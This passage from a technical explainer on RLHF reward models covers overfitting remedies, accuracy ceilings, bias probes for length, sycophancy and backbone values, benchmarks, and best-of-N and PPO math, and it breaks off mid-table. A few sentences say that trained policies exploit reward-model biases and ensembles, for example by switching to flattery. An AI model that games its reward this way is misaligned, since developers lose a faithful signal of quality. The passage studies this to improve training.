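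Zhu and colleagues describe this as penalising options that the data rarely covers. More exactly, such an option stays near its starting score, below the options that the data shows winning but above those it shows losing. Option 3 therefore scores higher than option 2, although they are equally good. This is harmless for a policy optimised to find the best response, but it would matter to someone who used the scores to filter out bad ones.

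### Softening the labels during training

One step of training avoids runaway scores but may leave the other scores far from their best values. Zhu and colleagues wanted to train for longer without the damage, and their method, iterative data smoothing, changes the labels as well as the model. It works like this:

1. Each comparison starts with a label of 1, meaning that the labeler's choice is certain.
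2. The model trains for one epoch on the current labels.
3. The model predicts the probability of each labeler's choice.
4. Each label moves part of the way towards that prediction: new label = (1 − β) × old label + β × prediction.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat.

The number β controls how fast the labels move, and it was 0.7 in the experiments with language models. For the beach post, the labeler chose summary B, and the reward model gave that choice a probability of 0.69. The label becomes 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.69, or 0.78. The loss for this pair now has a finite minimum, at a score gap of about 1.3, so training no longer pushes the scores apart without limit. If the model had learned from other comparisons to give the choice a probability of only 0.3, the new label would be 0.51, and the comparison would have almost no effect on which summary scores higher. That is useful if the labeler made a mistake,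 but it also discards the label if the labeler noticed something that the model had missed.

The theory depends on how fast the labels move relative to the scores. For a pair with many comparisons, the scores settle near their correct values before the labels have moved much. For a rare pair, the label moves towards the model's prediction before the scores have moved much, so the pair loses its influence. β must therefore be set so that the labels move slowly compared with learning on common pairs and quickly compared with learning on rare ones.

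Zhu and colleagues first tested the method in a simulation with 60 comparisons and either 10 or 20 options. Ordinary training overfitted, but with smoothing the loss fell and then levelled off. They also tried subtracting a margin of uncertainty from the scores of rarely compared options, but this also overfitted. They ran each setting with only one random seed.

Zhu and colleagues then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on HH-RLHF and on the Reddit summaries. At all three sizes, smoothing kept the validation loss from rising again, and the larger models gained more from it after the first epoch. The labels came from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they treated as the truth. This model generated choices according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so the noise was exactly the kind the theory assumes. Human labelers also make systematic errors,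 such as preferring copied text, and smoothing towards the model's predictions could reinforce an error that most of them share. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they studied random variation in the labels and that bias may also contribute to overfitting.

The method has two further weaknesses. First, if training continues long enough, every label drifts to one half and every score becomes equal, so someone still has to decide when to stop. A variant that avoids this in theory did worse in practice and overfitted. Second, the theorem requires the labels to change very little over the whole of training, but the experiments don't meet this condition. With β at 0.7, the original human choice has a direct weight of 0.09 after two updates and less than 0.03 after three. Zhu and colleagues also found it helpful to return to the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) at the end of each epoch,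 so some of the benefit may come from that.

### Comparing the remedies

The table shows the three-option example in the unlucky case where option 3 won its only comparison. Option 1's score is set to zero.

| Method | Option 2 | Option 3 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | −1.0 | −1.0 | Option 1 |
| Complete training | −1.0 | +∞ | Option 3 |
| Complete training with all labels set to 0.9 | −0.8 | +2.2 | Option 3 |
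| One step, rescaled | −1.0 | −0.5 | Option 1 |
| Data smoothing, stopped in time | about −1.0 | about −0.5 | Option 1 |

The third row is label smoothing, a common technique that replaces every label of 1 with a slightly lower number. At 0.9, the best gap for a pair with one label is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, instead of infinity. This reduces overconfidence by keeping the scores within bounds, but it leaves them in the wrong order because it treats a pair with one comparison the same as a pair with a thousand. It also shrinks the gap that was measured correctly from the data.

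Early stopping does better because it accounts for the amount of evidence. In this example, stopping after the first gap has settled but before the rare comparison has had much effect gives the same result as data smoothing, though smoothing makes it less critical when training stops. Early stopping is also the simplest remedy, since it needs only held-out comparisons and saved checkpoints. Zhu and colleagues evaluated and saved their models every 100 updates. At that rate, an epoch as short as InstructGPT's would give only five checkpoints, so saving more often makes sense.

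*Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) argues that the loss can cause overfitting, particularly on noisy data, because it ignores how much better one response is than the other. Adding a margin to the loss gives the model that information, but the loss still falls as the gap between the two scores grows, and a large margin on a wrong label pushes the scores apart even more strongly.

Another approach is to protect the backbone, which Yang and colleagues did by continuing to train the old output layer alongside the scalar head. Accuracy rose more on both of their outside test sets than on data similar to the training set. This suggests that ordinary training had overfitted the backbone to its dataset in a way that held-out comparisons from the same source would mostly not reveal.

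More varied data has a similar effect. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two collections of comparisons, one of 270,000 and one of 80,000, separately and together. For all five backbones with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the combination scored between 1.5 and 8.8 points higher on RewardBench 2 than the better single collection. Training on only part of either collection gave worse results. The gains reflect both more data and more variety, and their exact sizes are uncertain because Malik and colleagues used the benchmark itself to pick the best run for each combination. More data of the same kind seems to help less. When Stiennon and colleagues doubled the number of comparisons, validation accuracy rose by only about 1.1 points.

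These results come from different tests, so they can't show which remedy is best. The remedies are also easy to combine. Varied data and an extra language-modelling loss improve what the model learns, and early stopping limits how much noise it memorises.

### Variation between runs

Two reward models trained on the same data with the same settings can still turn out differently. Stiennon and colleagues found that results depended on the order of the comparisons and on the head's random starting weights. They therefore tried at least seven learning rates and between 3 and 10 random seeds for each reward model, and kept the model that did best on part of the validation set.

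The order of the comparisons matters more with a single epoch, because the model trains on each one only once. The learning rate also falls during training, so a comparison near the end of the pass changes the model much less than it would have earlier.

Trying several seeds probably improves accuracy only slightly. In the four runs by Huang and colleagues, accuracy varied by about 0.3 percentage points. If that is the standard deviation, the best of ten runs will on average be about half a point better than a typical one. Measurement error can easily be larger. On 2,000 held-out comparisons, an accuracy of 70 per cent has a standard error of about one point. Part of that error is common to all the runs, because they are all tested on the same comparisons, but some of the best run's lead will still be due to luck.

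Choosing a reward model by its validation accuracy is a mild form of overfitting to the validation set. The chosen model's validation accuracy overstates how well it will do on new comparisons, and the overstatement grows as researchers try more seeds, learning rates and checkpoints. Stiennon and colleagues set aside 1,913 validation posts for making choices during development and left them out of their published evaluations. Anyone who chooses a reward model this way also needs a separate test set.

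### Whether the one-epoch rule still holds

Many developers now follow the one-epoch rule without testing it. *RLBFF* (2025) trains its Bradley-Terry model for one epoch on the grounds that such models "are known to overfit beyond 1 epoch", citing earlier papers, including the one by Zhu and colleagues. It also limits its other scalar models to one epoch to keep the comparison fair. Its generative reward models, which derive a score from the probability of answering "Yes" or "No", train for three epochs.

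A 72-billion-parameter reward model from December 2025 provides better evidence, because its developers tried longer training and found that a single epoch worked best. They put a linear head on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss and a learning rate of 0.000002. The training set had 82,000 comparisons, which made about 320 updates at a batch size of 256. About 46,000 of the comparisons came from two human-annotated datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, after the developers removed the HelpSteer3 pairs that annotators had rated as similar.

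They also generated their own comparisons, in which the worse response came from the stronger of two language models. They gave the stronger model a slightly altered question, so that its answer was well written but off topic, and gave the weaker model the original question. The reward model therefore can't learn to pick the better response in these pairs by recognising which one is better written.

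Scores on RewardBench rose with the size of the backbone, from 92.0 with 7 billion parameters to 95.2 with 72 billion, and the smaller models' scores depended more on style than on overall quality. The larger networks generalised better here, although they could in principle memorise more. A backbone that had already trained on 15 million preference comparisons was ahead at first but finished at 94.1, slightly behind the ordinary one.

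Malik and colleagues reached a different conclusion earlier in 2025. They trained 120 reward models for one, two or three epochs, with three learning rates. They report the best model for each of 18 combinations of backbone and data, and eight of those models were trained for two epochs. Several of the reward models that worked well for PPO were also trained for more than one epoch, so the extra epochs didn't necessarily harm the policy.

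This is good evidence that a second epoch often does no harm, but weak evidence that it helps. If the number of epochs made no difference and Malik and colleagues had tried all three equally often, about six of the 18 models would be two-epoch models by chance. They also measured mostly accuracy, which inflated score gaps don't change, whereas Ouyang and colleagues saw the damage in the loss.

The labels may explain some of the disagreement. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the larger of the two collections that Malik and colleagues used. A single machine judge is probably more consistent than a team of people, which would leave less noise for the reward model to memorise in a second epoch. The 72-billion-parameter model was trained mostly on human judgments, as the OpenAI models were. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying the source of the labels and the number of epochs together.

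One epoch is the right default for human comparisons. A second is worth trying when the labels are unusually consistent, as long as the developers save checkpoints throughout training and track both loss and accuracy on held-out prompts.

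## Testing a reward model: accuracy, probes and known biases

Researchers usually test a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, which is the share of pairs where it gives the higher score to the response the labeler chose. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, and the models in the OpenAI papers scored about 70. That is better than it sounds because labelers often disagree with each other, and when two labelers make opposite choices about the same pair, a model can match only one of them.

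### How high accuracy can go

Suppose that two labelers agree on 73 per cent of pairs, and that a model is tested against one label per pair. The best possible model always picks the response that most labelers prefer. If a share p of labelers prefers that response, the model matches a randomly chosen label with probability p, while two random labelers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The highest possible accuracy depends on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs:

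- If every pair is equally hard, then p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73, which gives p = 0.84. The best possible accuracy is about 84 per cent.
- If labelers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, 46 per cent of pairs must be unanimous. Labelers agree on all of those and on half of the others, which makes 46 + 27 = 73 per cent. The best model also matches all of the first group and half of the second, so its accuracy is 73 per cent too.

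Every other mixture falls between these two. If p = 0.5 + q, the agreement rate is 0.5 + 2q², so 73 per cent agreement means that q² averages 0.115. The average of q is then largest (0.34) when all pairs have the same q, and smallest (0.23) when every q is either 0 or 0.5.

A reward model can predict labels better than another labeler does, because it only has to learn the choice most labelers would make, while a single labeler's choices also reflect that person's mistakes and tastes. So a model whose accuracy matches the rate at which labelers agree with each other hasn't necessarily learned everything the labels contain.

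Extra labels on the same pairs narrow the range for the accuracy ceiling. On pairs of summaries written by a small supervised model, Stiennon and colleagues found that two labelers agreed 68.6 per cent of the time, which puts the ceiling between 69 and 80 per cent. A vote of at least three other labelers matched a labeler's choice 74.4 per cent of the time. Voting would not have improved on the agreement rate if every pair had been either unanimous or evenly split, whereas a vote of exactly three would reach 74.4 per cent if all the pairs were equally hard. The true ceiling is therefore probably well above the agreement rate. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model matched labelers' choices 70.8 per cent of the time, which leaves some room for improvement, though each of these measured rates has a standard error of about two points.

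### What more data and larger models add

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons to measure how data and model size affect accuracy. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Over the whole range, that is roughly 3 points from eight times the data and 11 points from 81 times the parameters. In the open reproduction by Huang and colleagues, accuracy rose by about 2.2 points per doubling of model size, so the size effect seems reliable.

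At these rates, another 5 points of accuracy would take either about 1.5 million comparisons or a model seven times as large. Both estimates are optimistic, because gains shrink as accuracy approaches its ceiling. The original comparisons took thousands of hours to label, so a larger backbone was the cheaper way to improve. The data estimate also assumes that new comparisons would be of the same quality as the original ones. The experiments with cleaned public datasets suggest that better labels can help far more than extra ones.

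### New labelers, new texts and better policies

A high score on held-out comparisons could mean that the model has learned the habits of particular labelers. Ouyang and colleagues checked this by dividing their labelers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. They did this for every group, with three random seeds. Accuracy was 69.6 per cent on the labelers left out and 72.4 per cent on those who had supplied training data, which the main text describes as a small decrease. The appendix prints the two figures in the opposite order, but the main text's version is much more plausible, because a model is unlikely to predict new labelers better than the ones it was trained on.

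A loss of 2.8 points is modest, but Stiennon and colleagues had to double their data more than twice to gain as much. The experiment shows that the reward model was not specific to a few individuals. Because all five groups had passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions, it does not show how well the model would predict people with different training or values.

Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on new kinds of text. The table shows the percentage of individual labelers' choices that each method matched. Both summaries in each pair come from the same model, which makes the pairs harder to judge than pairs drawn from a mix of good and bad sources.

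| Source of the summaries | Another labeler | Vote of several labelers | 6.7B reward model | Picking the longer summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised model, Reddit | 68.6 | 74.4 | 70.8 | 54.4 |
| 6.7B supervised model, Reddit | 70.8 | 73.1 | 69.7 | 56.9 |
| 6.7B policy trained on the reward, Reddit | 60.4 | 66.0 | 62.3 | 55.8 |
| 6.7B supervised model, news | 66.9 | 74.5 | 66.5 | 62.4 |

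The reward model had trained only on Reddit posts, yet on news it matched labelers almost exactly as often as they matched each other. That is good evidence of transfer, but a less impressive achievement than it first appears. Always picking the longer summary matched labelers 62.4 per cent of the time on news, only four points behind. (The main text gives 62.4 per cent as the accuracy of the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model on news. The appendix gives 64.8 per cent for that model and 62.4 for length, so the main text probably used the wrong entry.)

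The reward model's accuracy fell from about 70 per cent on summaries from supervised models to 62 per cent on summaries from the trained policy. Agreement between labellers also fell, from 71 to 60 per cent, because the policy's summaries were more alike in quality and so harder to rank. The fall in accuracy could reflect these harder comparisons, a reward model that was less reliable on the policy's summaries, or both. With agreement at 60 per cent, the highest accuracy a reward model could reach is somewhere between 60 and 73 per cent, so this one may have been close to that ceiling or about ten points below it. The agreement figure also has a standard error of nearly six points. A fall in accuracy on a better policy's outputs is therefore hard to interpret unless several people have labelled the same pairs.

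Choosing the summary with the higher probability under a supervised model matched the labelers' preferences on these pairs slightly less often than chance.

### Probes with a known answer

Average accuracy doesn't reveal which features of a text affect the score. Researchers can find out by changing one feature at a time, in a way that makes the text clearly better or worse, and checking whether the score moves in the right direction. Stiennon and colleagues built several such probes. The table shows how often the reward models gave the better text the higher score, in per cent:

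| Better text | Worse text | 1.3B model | 6.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary | The same summary with the people's roles reversed | 93.1 | 97.4 |
| The post's title | The title of another post in the same forum | 98.8 | 97.2 |
| The post's first three sentences | The same sentences in a random order | 68.1 | 75.5 |
| The poster's own summary | Three random sentences from the post | 69.5 | 59.5 |
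| The post's title | The same title written twice | 84.6 | 58.4 |
| The poster's own summary of an embarrassing story | The same summary plus "What should I do?" | 34.3 | 74.5 |

Reversing roles might turn "my boss shouted at me" into "I shouted at my boss", which would hardly change a measure of word overlap. The larger reward model still detected 97 per cent of the reversals, which shows that its score depends on who did what to whom.

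The larger model did much worse than the smaller one on repeated titles. It scored a single title above the repeated version only 58 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for the smaller model, even though repetition adds no information. It was also worse at rejecting random sentences. Greater size raised average accuracy but made some faults worse, so researchers need to rerun the probes on each new model.

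The last row of the table shows a shortcut that probably came from the training data. About two thirds of the Reddit posts were about relationships, and many of those ended by asking for advice. The embarrassing stories came from a forum where people don't ask for advice, so adding "What should I do?" made those summaries worse. The smaller model still scored the version with the question higher about two thirds of the time. The larger model had mostly learned when the question was appropriate.

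In another probe, labelers made small improvements to existing summaries, and other labelers compared the two versions without knowing which was edited. According to the appendix, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 83.7 per cent of the time, while people preferred it 85.6 per cent of the time. Some of the model's errors show gaps in its understanding. In one summary, about a friend who smashes the writer's phone, a labeler corrected "friend" to "phone" in the phrase "I lost a good friend", and the reward model scored the corrected version 0.64 lower.

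### Length

The edits also revealed a bias towards longer summaries. For edits that shortened a summary, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6 per cent of the time, while people preferred it 76.4 per cent of the time. The appendix gives 66.0 and 76.2 per cent for the same test. For edits that lengthened a summary, it gives 89.2 per cent for the model and 88.6 per cent for people. Only about a quarter of the edits shortened the text, so the overall average is high despite the bias.

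These results are better evidence of bias than a plain correlation between score and length. On Reddit summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, the reward model scored the longer summary higher 60 per cent of the time, while individual labelers chose it 57 per cent of the time. Random slips by labelers could produce this gap even if the reward model had no bias towards length. If the majority preferred the longer summary in 60 per cent of pairs, and each labeler departed from the majority as often as the agreement rate suggests, individual labelers would choose the longer summary about 57 per cent of the time. Random slips can't explain the result for shortening edits, because they would pull people's rate towards 50 per cent, and it stayed well above the model's.

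*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) reviews several ways to remove length bias. Singhal and colleagues suggested balancing the training data by length and adding a length penalty during training. ODIN splits the reward into one part for quality and another for length, then discards the length part when training the policy.

The simplest correction for length bias subtracts a fixed amount per character from the model's score. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses a penalty of 0.001 per character as a baseline. An extra 500 characters then lower a response's score by 0.5 points, which turns a predicted tie into a 62 per cent preference for the shorter response. The deduction is the same whether the extra text repeats the answer or explains a necessary step. A more flexible baseline estimates how the average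 score varies with length and subtracts that trend. This assumes that the whole trend is bias. The paper's own method changes the activity of selected neurons while the model computes its score. It handles five types of bias together and chooses the number of neurons for each from seven options, giving 16,807 combinations.

Any correction for length has to separate padding from useful detail, and can easily go too far. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) discusses Fein and colleagues' finding that the length bias of leading reward models had reversed. The models had become worse at preferring a correct but wordy maths solution to a short, incorrect one. *Reward Bias Substitution* attributes this to the way developers had selected training data by length. A test that measured only the correlation between length and score could miss the loss of accuracy and make the correction look successful.

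Correcting a model that developers have already adjusted can also backfire. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applied a correction to reward models that had been trained to have no length bias. In four tests, the rank correlation between score and length was between 0.27 and 0.47 before the correction. After the correction, it rose from 0.37 to 0.44 in one test and did not clearly change in the other three. The initial correlations don't prove bias, since longer responses may be better or may come from prompts with higher scores. Still, the rise is a reason to test whether a model needs a standard correction before applying it.

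Removing one bias may strengthen another. If a policy can no longer raise its score by writing longer answers, it may use headings or flattery instead. *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that the early experiments with length-balanced data measured no trait other than length, so they can't show whether other biases grew. A useful test of any remedy would therefore measure overall accuracy, the targeted bias and several other biases before and after.

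### Style and agreement with the user

Reward models can also favour confident wording, lists or other formatting regardless of content. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of the field, describes RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model detects subtle changes in content and whether differences in style distort its scores. One remedy, called Crome, adds training pairs that differ in quality and pairs that differ only in style, so that the model has to learn the distinction. The training data for the 72-billion-parameter reward model of December 2025 similarly included pairs in which the losing response was well written but off-topic.

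Sycophancy means favouring responses that agree with the user even when the user is wrong. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* lists sycophancy and length among the biases that reward models learn from human preference data. Sycophancy is particularly hard to detect with held-out comparisons because, if labelers tend to choose answers that agree with the user, a model with the same preference will predict their choices more accurately. The same is true of any bias that most labelers share, such as the preference for copied sentences in the 2019 summaries.

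Testing for such a bias requires questions whose correct answers don't depend on the labelers. For example, researchers could score a correct and an incorrect response to a factual question, then add a sentence to the prompt in which the user endorses the incorrect one and score both again. If the incorrect response scores higher only after this addition, the model is rewarding agreement. This is the same method as the Reddit probes, except that it edits the prompt instead of the responses.

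Combining several reward models is a more general remedy, because averaging their scores cancels errors that differ between them. According to the same review, Eisenstein and colleagues found that policies exploited ensembles less than single reward models but still exploited them, because the individual models often shared the same errors. Reward models trained on the same labels tend to share the labelers' biases, which averaging can't remove.

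### Preferences inherited from the backbone

Some biases come from a reward model's backbone, the pretrained language model it is built on, rather than from the comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) traced differences between reward models to their backbones. They gave the models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the vocabulary as a possible answer. In an earlier study, Christian had compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same comparisons. The one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama favored versions of "Freedom".

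To measure such differences, the researchers used a list of words that psychologists associate with agency (individual goals, such as success and freedom) or communion (relationships, such as love and family). They tested ten leading reward models with 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models.

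The backbones already differed in this way before they became reward models. Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the probabilities that the Gemma and Llama language models assigned to these words, both after pretraining alone and after further training for chat. They also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. Because the ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the starting probabilities by an exponential function of the reward, the log ratio of two models' probabilities can serve as the reward that would turn one model into the other. The raw log ratio takes extreme values for tokens that neither model would ever produce, so the researchers weighted it by the average of the two probabilities. For turning Gemma into Llama, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of model sizes, and the gap generally grew with size.

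Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, with identical data and settings. The difference between the two was largest at the start and narrowed quickly. With 77,000 comparisons, it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to largely remove it. The source of the comparisons mattered little. Reward models built on Qwen favoured communion even more strongly than those built on Gemma, and 100,000 comparisons didn't close the gap between them and the others.

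More data is therefore only a partial remedy, and one technique for improving reward models may weaken its effect. Yang and colleagues kept the old output layer during training to preserve the backbone's features, which raised accuracy on unfamiliar text. Their Llama-based and Gemma-based models still differed strikingly from each other after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Preserving the backbone's features may also preserve its preferences, but nobody has yet tested this separately from the other differences in training.

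One-word answers are an unusual test, and a preference for "Freedom" over "Love" may have little effect on how a response about flea treatments is scored. But Christian and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which longer answers showed the same general pattern. They trained with LoRA, and training the whole backbone might have removed more of the difference. Still, their results show that when the comparisons contain little evidence about a question, the scores can depend partly on pretraining, and accuracy on ordinary comparisons won't reveal this. Building the reward model from the same model family as the policy works well for PPO, but it may make this harder to correct because both models start with the same preferences.

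### Public benchmarks

Held-out comparisons from a developer's own dataset can't rank reward models from different developers, so researchers also use public benchmarks. RewardBench was the first to gain wide use. It has 2,985 prompts with two responses each and covers chat, difficult chat questions, safety and reasoning. By late 2024 it no longer reliably identified the best models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning.

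A model that chooses between only two responses is also likely to make lucky guesses. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) studied generative reward models, which write a critique of both responses before choosing one, and compared their critiques with those of human annotators. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique with 26 per cent of its correct choices, and a 7-billion-parameter model did so with 44 per cent. On maths problems with many possible answers, correct answers almost never came with faulty reasoning. Another language model judged whether each critique matched the annotator's, so it may have rejected some valid criticisms that the annotator hadn't made. A scalar head gives no critique to inspect, so probes and harder tests are more important.

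Malik and colleagues reduced the role of luck in RewardBench 2, where a guess among four responses is usually right only 25 per cent of the time. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, and about 70 per cent of them are questions that people had asked chatbots and that had not appeared in earlier tests. It covers six areas:

- Factuality tests whether the model detects made-up information and other errors.
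- Precise instruction following uses constraints that a program can check, such as answering without the letter "u".
- Mathematics ranges from school geometry to university calculus.
- Safety tests whether the model favours appropriate refusals and appropriate help.
- Focus uses well-written responses to a slightly different question.
- Ties uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.

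The last area tests how a reward model scores different correct answers to the same question, which ordinary accuracy doesn't measure. A reward model may score "red" far above "green" even though both are correct, and a policy trained on those scores would learn to answer "red" every time. RewardBench 2 therefore checks that every correct answer scores above every incorrect one, and that the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

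Leading models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. Part of the drop comes from having to rank the correct response above three incorrect ones. A model that ranks it above any single incorrect response 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, ranks it above all three only 73 per cent of the time. The tasks are also harder. The best model, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, scored 98 per cent on focus and 97 on safety but only 66 on precise instructions. Most other leading models scored below 55 on precise instructions, so a model with a high average can still have a serious weakness in one area.

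### When accuracy predicts usefulness

A reward model is useful if it leads to better responses, and accuracy predicts this much better for best-of-N sampling than for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between accuracy and best-of-N performance when the reward model chose among 16 responses to each prompt, on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. Factuality scores were the most predictive overall, while mathematics scores were especially predictive of results in mathematics and coding.

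With PPO, benchmark scores identified the weakest reward models but didn't distinguish among the rest. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Most reward models from the policy's own lineage raised its average to about 60, the level that direct preference optimisation reached with the same comparisons. A reward model was less useful if it came from a different lineage or if the prompts in its training comparisons differed from those used in PPO. Other benchmarks also predicted best-of-N results well and PPO results poorly, so the problem wasn't specific to RewardBench 2.

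Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer an explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. Suppose that a policy writes three summaries of the beach post with equal probability, and that C is better than B and B is better than A:

| | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Pairs in the right order | Variance |
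|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 3 of 3 | 0.00007 |
| Reward model 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2 of 3 | 0.26 |

Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely in proportion to how far its score is above the policy's average. C scores 0.01 above the average under the first reward model and 0.2 above it under the second. Training with the second model therefore initially makes C, the best summary, more likely 20 times as fast, even though that model ranks B too high. With enough training, the policy would settle on B, the second-best summary, under the second model. Under the first it would eventually settle on C, but training might stop long before then.

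Best-of-N doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the order of the scores. Best-of-N with the first reward model would select C immediately. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-N, which helps explain why benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-N results so well.

The variance here is the spread of scores among responses the current policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises tenfold. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while training with a very inaccurate one is fast. This second result applies to a simplified policy in which each response has its own adjustable probability.

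Multiplying all the scores by 100 would speed up training with the first reward model in the example, so Razin and colleagues put every model on the same overall scale before comparing them. Even then, training is slow if a reward model separates texts well in general but gives nearly equal scores to the ones a particular policy writes. The same reward model can therefore work well for training one policy and poorly for another. This could account for some of the lineage effect that Malik and colleagues found, but they didn't measure the variance of the scores in their PPO runs.

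To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model as a stand-in for human judgment. They trained five new reward models on its preferences, varying how many of the training comparisons came from the policy's own responses. They also made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the original model's scores without changing their order. The table shows four of these and the stand-in itself:

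| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| The stand-in for human judgment | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

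They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against each reward model. The perfectly accurate model with small gaps between its scores improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, one learned reward model even worked better than the stand-in that defined the right answers. After one epoch, the policy's improvement correlated at 0.83 with the variance of the reward model's scores, at 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy, and negatively with accuracy alone.

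That negative correlation may not hold in general, because it comes from only six reward models, one of which the researchers deliberately made accurate but slow. Accuracy also became more important as training continued, because an inaccurate reward eventually stops improving the policy or makes it worse. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but the real improvement was smaller because the model's accuracy was low.

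The two accuracy columns matter more for everyday testing. Benchmarks use responses from other models, and the reward model trained only on other models' responses was the most accurate of the five on those. On the policy's own responses, it was the least accurate and also had the lowest variance. A developer choosing by benchmark score would have picked the least suitable of the five for this policy. Developers can avoid this by sampling several responses to each training prompt from the policy they intend to train. They can measure the spread of the scores without human labels, and a few hundred new comparisons of the same responses would give a rough estimate of accuracy on that policy's output.

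## Using the score in summarisation and instruction following

A trained reward model can improve a language model's output in two ways. Best-of-N sampling generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, while reinforcement learning trains the language model to write higher-scoring responses. OpenAI researchers tried both on summaries and used reinforcement learning with PPO for their final models.

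### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N needs no training beyond the reward model. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, even best-of-4 significantly increased human preference for the output. A larger N takes more computation, since best-of-64 means writing and scoring 64 summaries for each one that a reader sees.

A larger N also moves the output further from what the base model usually writes. Researchers measure this distance with the KL divergence. For each response, they take the logarithm of how many times more likely the new policy makes it than the base model did, and then average over the new policy's responses. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The usual formula for best-of-N is

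KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

Best-of-N selects a sampled response only if the other N − 1 samples all score lower. For a response that scores higher than a share u of the base model's responses, this has probability u^(N−1). The response also has N chances to be among the samples, so best-of-N multiplies its likelihood by a factor of N × u^(N−1). With N = 64, the highest-scoring response becomes 64 times as likely, while one that scores higher than 90 per cent of the others becomes about 12 times less likely. Among selected responses, log u averages −1/N, so the average logarithm of this factor is log N − (N − 1)/N.

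| N | KL from the base model (nats) | Same distance as sampling only from the top |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 53% |
| 8 | 1.2 | 30% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 4.2% |
| 512 | 5.2 | 0.5% |
| 2,048 | 6.6 | 0.1% |

The last column uses the fact that a policy restricted to a set of responses has a KL equal to minus the logarithm of that set's original probability.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the KL. The derivation above assumes that no two samples are the same. If a model answers a question with either "red" or "blue", each half the time, best-of-64 can at most double the probability of the better answer. The true KL is then about 0.7 nats, while the formula gives 3.2. For summaries of 30 or 40 tokens, where samples rarely repeat exactly, the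 formula should be close.

Best-of-N is also a convenient way to test a scoring method, because researchers can raise N and check whether people like the winners more. Stiennon and colleagues did this with ROUGE and three reward models, up to N = 2,048. Quality peaked at a smaller N with ROUGE than with any of the reward models, and the peak was substantially lower.

### The reward in PPO

In PPO, the reward for a complete response is its score minus the KL penalty:

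R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)].

Here π(y|x) is the probability the policy gives to response y after prompt x, π_SFT(y|x) is the probability the supervised starting model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The log ratio averaged over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence.

The log ratio is a sum over tokens. If the policy gives the word "cycling" a probability of 0.30 and the starting model gives it 0.06, that token adds log 5, or 1.6, to the sum. With β at 0.05, as in the final summarisation models, this lowers the reward by 0.08. A token that is less likely under the policy than under the starting model reduces the sum.

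The two summaries of the beach post had scores of 0.4 and 1.2. Suppose that summary A is close to what the starting model would write, with a log ratio of 2, and that summary B has a log ratio of 14:

| | Score | Log ratio | Reward with β = 0.05 | Reward with β = 0.10 |
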